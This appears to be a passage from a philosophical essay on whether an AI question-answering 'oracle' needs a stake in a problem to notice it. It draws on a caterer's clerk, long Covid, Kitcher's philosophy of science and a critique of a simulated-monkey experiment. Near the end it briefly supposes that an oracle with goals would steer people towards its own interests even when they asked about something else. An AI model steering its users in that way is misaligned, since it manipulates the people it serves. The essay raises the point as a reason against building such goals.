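Professionals often find problems that aren't their own. Suppose a caterer's clerk, who has no religion and eats anything, is checking an order for a Muslim wedding. She notices that the marshmallows contain pork gelatine. The couple hadn't asked about the marshmallows, but the clerk finds the problem because she knows what matters to the couple.

A defender of the third premise can reply that the clerk has other concerns. She wants to keep her job, and she knows from experience how it feels when a special day goes wrong. Perhaps finding a problem requires a stake in something, though not necessarily in that problem. But the defender then needs to explain how caring about one thing helps a person notice what matters to someone who cares about something else. The clerk's experience taught her what upsets people, but she might have learned much of that from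 books. Her wish to keep her job makes her check the order, but so would an instruction to check every order.

Haugeland would probably point out that the clerk can take responsibility for a mistake and be ashamed of it, while an oracle can't. This is a good reason to have a person sign off the order, but the machine might still notice the gelatine first.

The couple have a concern, and the clerk represents it, meaning she knows what it is and takes it into account. A scanner could instead apply a fixed score, flagging every product that contains an ingredient on a list. All three would catch the gelatine, but the list may not cover everything the couple care about. If the caterer invites them to taste the menu at noon during Ramadan, when they will be fasting, the scanner will flag nothing, while the clerk may notice the date because she understands why the list exists.

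AM's measure of interest was a fixed score, because the program couldn't check whether the rules still served Lenat's purpose. A language model is closer to the clerk, since it would probably detect the clash with Ramadan if somebody gave it the date and the couple's religion.

### Learning what people find worth asking

If representing a concern is enough, an oracle could learn from human records what people care about and which questions they have found worth asking. Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?* describes Intelligent Go-Explore, a game-playing system that keeps an archive of interesting situations and returns to them to explore further. A language model picks the interesting situations, so nobody has to write rules for what counts as interesting, as Lenat did. In a text game about collecting coins, the system won 22 of 25 games, and the competing methods won none. But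 the game had already set the goal, so the model had to judge only which situations were promising for collecting coins, not whether coins were worth wanting.

The sceptic replies that old records won't help when people's interests are new or disputed. Long Covid seems to be an example of a new interest. In early 2020, health authorities expected people with mild Covid-19 to recover in about two weeks. Patients who were still exhausted long after that recognised the problem before most doctors did. They found one another online, and in May, Elisa Perego, an archaeologist who had been ill herself, began using the name "long Covid".

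The patients had the most at stake, but they also had the most information, since they knew they were still ill. Their concern wasn't really new, because people have always minded being too tired to climb the stairs. A system that had learned this from older records might have noticed that the patients' posts conflicted with the official advice. Records would help much less with something nobody had minded before, but such cases seem rarer than new threats to things people already care about.

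Identifying a problem is harder when people disagree about what is in someone's interest. Many doctors see a child's deafness as a medical problem, while many Deaf people see it as membership of a community with its own language. A system that learned mainly from medical journals would probably find a problem in the child's hearing, but one that learned from Deaf writers might find it in a school where nobody signs. As with the finance director and the daughter who saw a readmission differently, more data wouldn't show which view is right. Having a stake doesn't settle it either, because hearing parents and Deaf adults both have a great deal at stake and still disagree.

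### Truths worth knowing

Scientists can't avoid these disputes by caring only about the truth. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher points out that there are endless truths nobody has any reason to look for. The exact number of leaves on a particular street this morning is one example. Science aims at significant truths, and Kitcher argues that significance depends on human interests, including plain curiosity.

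Kitcher compares science with mapmaking. A map of the London Underground distorts distances and leaves out most of the streets, but it serves passengers well. A walker needs a different map. No map is best for every purpose, and he thinks that, similarly, no ranking of scientific questions is correct regardless of what people want to do or understand.

That leaves the question of whose interests should count. In Kitcher's ideal of "well-ordered science", people with different preferences learn from experts what research could offer and hear what others need. Their preferences may change as a result, and they then set the research agenda together. Sider would measure a question by how much its answer would benefit humanity, and Kitcher's procedure is one way to decide what counts as a benefit.

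Kitcher's account supports the first two premises, even for pure science, but not the third. A technician bored by malaria can still notice that a batch of blood samples doesn't fit the accepted theory. Kitcher wants the agenda to reflect people's interests, but this doesn't require every inquirer to share them. His account does imply that human scientists need a standard of worth beyond truth, as the oracle did when the town council asked about its budget.

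### Five hungry monkeys

Another response is to give the machine something like a stake. Su (2026), in *Autonomous Question Formation for Large Language Model–Driven AI Systems*, proposes a system that forms questions from its internal state, its surroundings and its dealings with other systems. Its designer gives it the overall goal of "living better". If a sensor reading x differs from its normal value by more than a threshold δ, so that

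|x − x_normal| > δ,

the system forms a question and puts it to a language model. A robot with a low battery, for example, might ask where to recharge. The full proposal also includes learning from experience which questions lead to good results.

Su's experiment was much simpler. Five simulated monkeys share a field with 60 vegetables. Each monkey gets hungry every eight hours, which makes 300 meals over 20 days. After a monkey eats a vegetable, another takes four days to grow in its place if the monkey waters it, and eight days if not. Each monkey also has a 50% chance of being unhappy on any day. A monkey that fails to greet an unhappy one won't water the vegetable it has eaten. Su compared three versions:

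| What guides the monkeys | Waterings per day | Greetings per day | Missed meals in 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger only, with no watering | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| A language model that receives the monkey's state and the number of vegetables | 9.35 | 0 | 50 |
| A language model that also receives the other monkeys' moods | 12.9 | 14.1 | 20 |

The first result follows from the rules. Monkeys that never water eat the whole field in four days and then wait four days for anything to grow back. They miss all 15 daily meals on 8 of the 20 days, for a total of 120 missed meals. The first comparison therefore shows mainly that watering helps. Su reports that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but the published averages and spreads imply about 5%. Su's tests also treat the 20 days as independent, although what the monkeys eat on one day affects how much food they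 have later.

The third version did best, but Su wrote the rule that makes greetings matter and supplied the moods and the option to greet. Su counted vegetables, waterings, greetings and missed meals but didn't score the questions, so the results can't show whether the system found good ones. The monkey experiment also didn't test the part of the proposal about learning to ask better questions.

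The monkeys' hunger doesn't amount to a concern. It is a signal that arrives every eight hours, and Su describes no effect of a missed meal on the monkey. The hunger doesn't meet Jaeger and colleagues' standard, because the goal comes from outside and the monkey has no life to maintain. It also doesn't meet a less demanding standard, which might only require that a concern shape what the system notices in many situations and compete with its other concerns.

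The monkeys had the same hunger in all three versions, so the differences between the versions can't show what a stake contributes. Su changed the actions available to the monkeys and the information they received. The last improvement, from 50 missed meals to 20, came from information about how other monkeys felt, which has more to do with representing another's state than with having a stake.

### Which premise to give up

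The sceptic should give up the third premise. The clerk found a problem in a concern she didn't share, and nobody has shown why she needed her other concerns to do so. Without that premise, the sceptic can still say that an oracle depends on people for its standard of worth.

The defender should accept this, and the second premise with it, because a fact becomes a problem only when it bears on somebody's concerns. Attacking the fourth premise instead would mean building an oracle that cares about things, and Bengio and colleagues left goals out of their design for safety reasons. An oracle that wanted people to study malaria would have a motive to steer them towards it, even when they had asked about something else.

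An experiment could test the third premise by varying the stake while keeping the information the same. Suppose a housing association assigns applicants at random to two blocks of flats. Before anyone moves in, it gives all the applicants the plans, repair records and old complaint letters for the first block, and asks what problems the managers have missed. A language model answers the same question from the same papers. A year later, the residents of the first block judge all the suggestions without knowing who made them.

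If the future residents did much better than the other applicants, a stake in the particular problem would seem to matter. They might just have read more carefully, though, so the association should also pay some of the other applicants for good suggestions. If both groups of people did better than the model, the sceptic could argue that having a stake in something is what matters, although a better model might match them a year later. The third premise would be very hard to defend if the model did as well as the future residents, including on complaints unlike any in the old letters.
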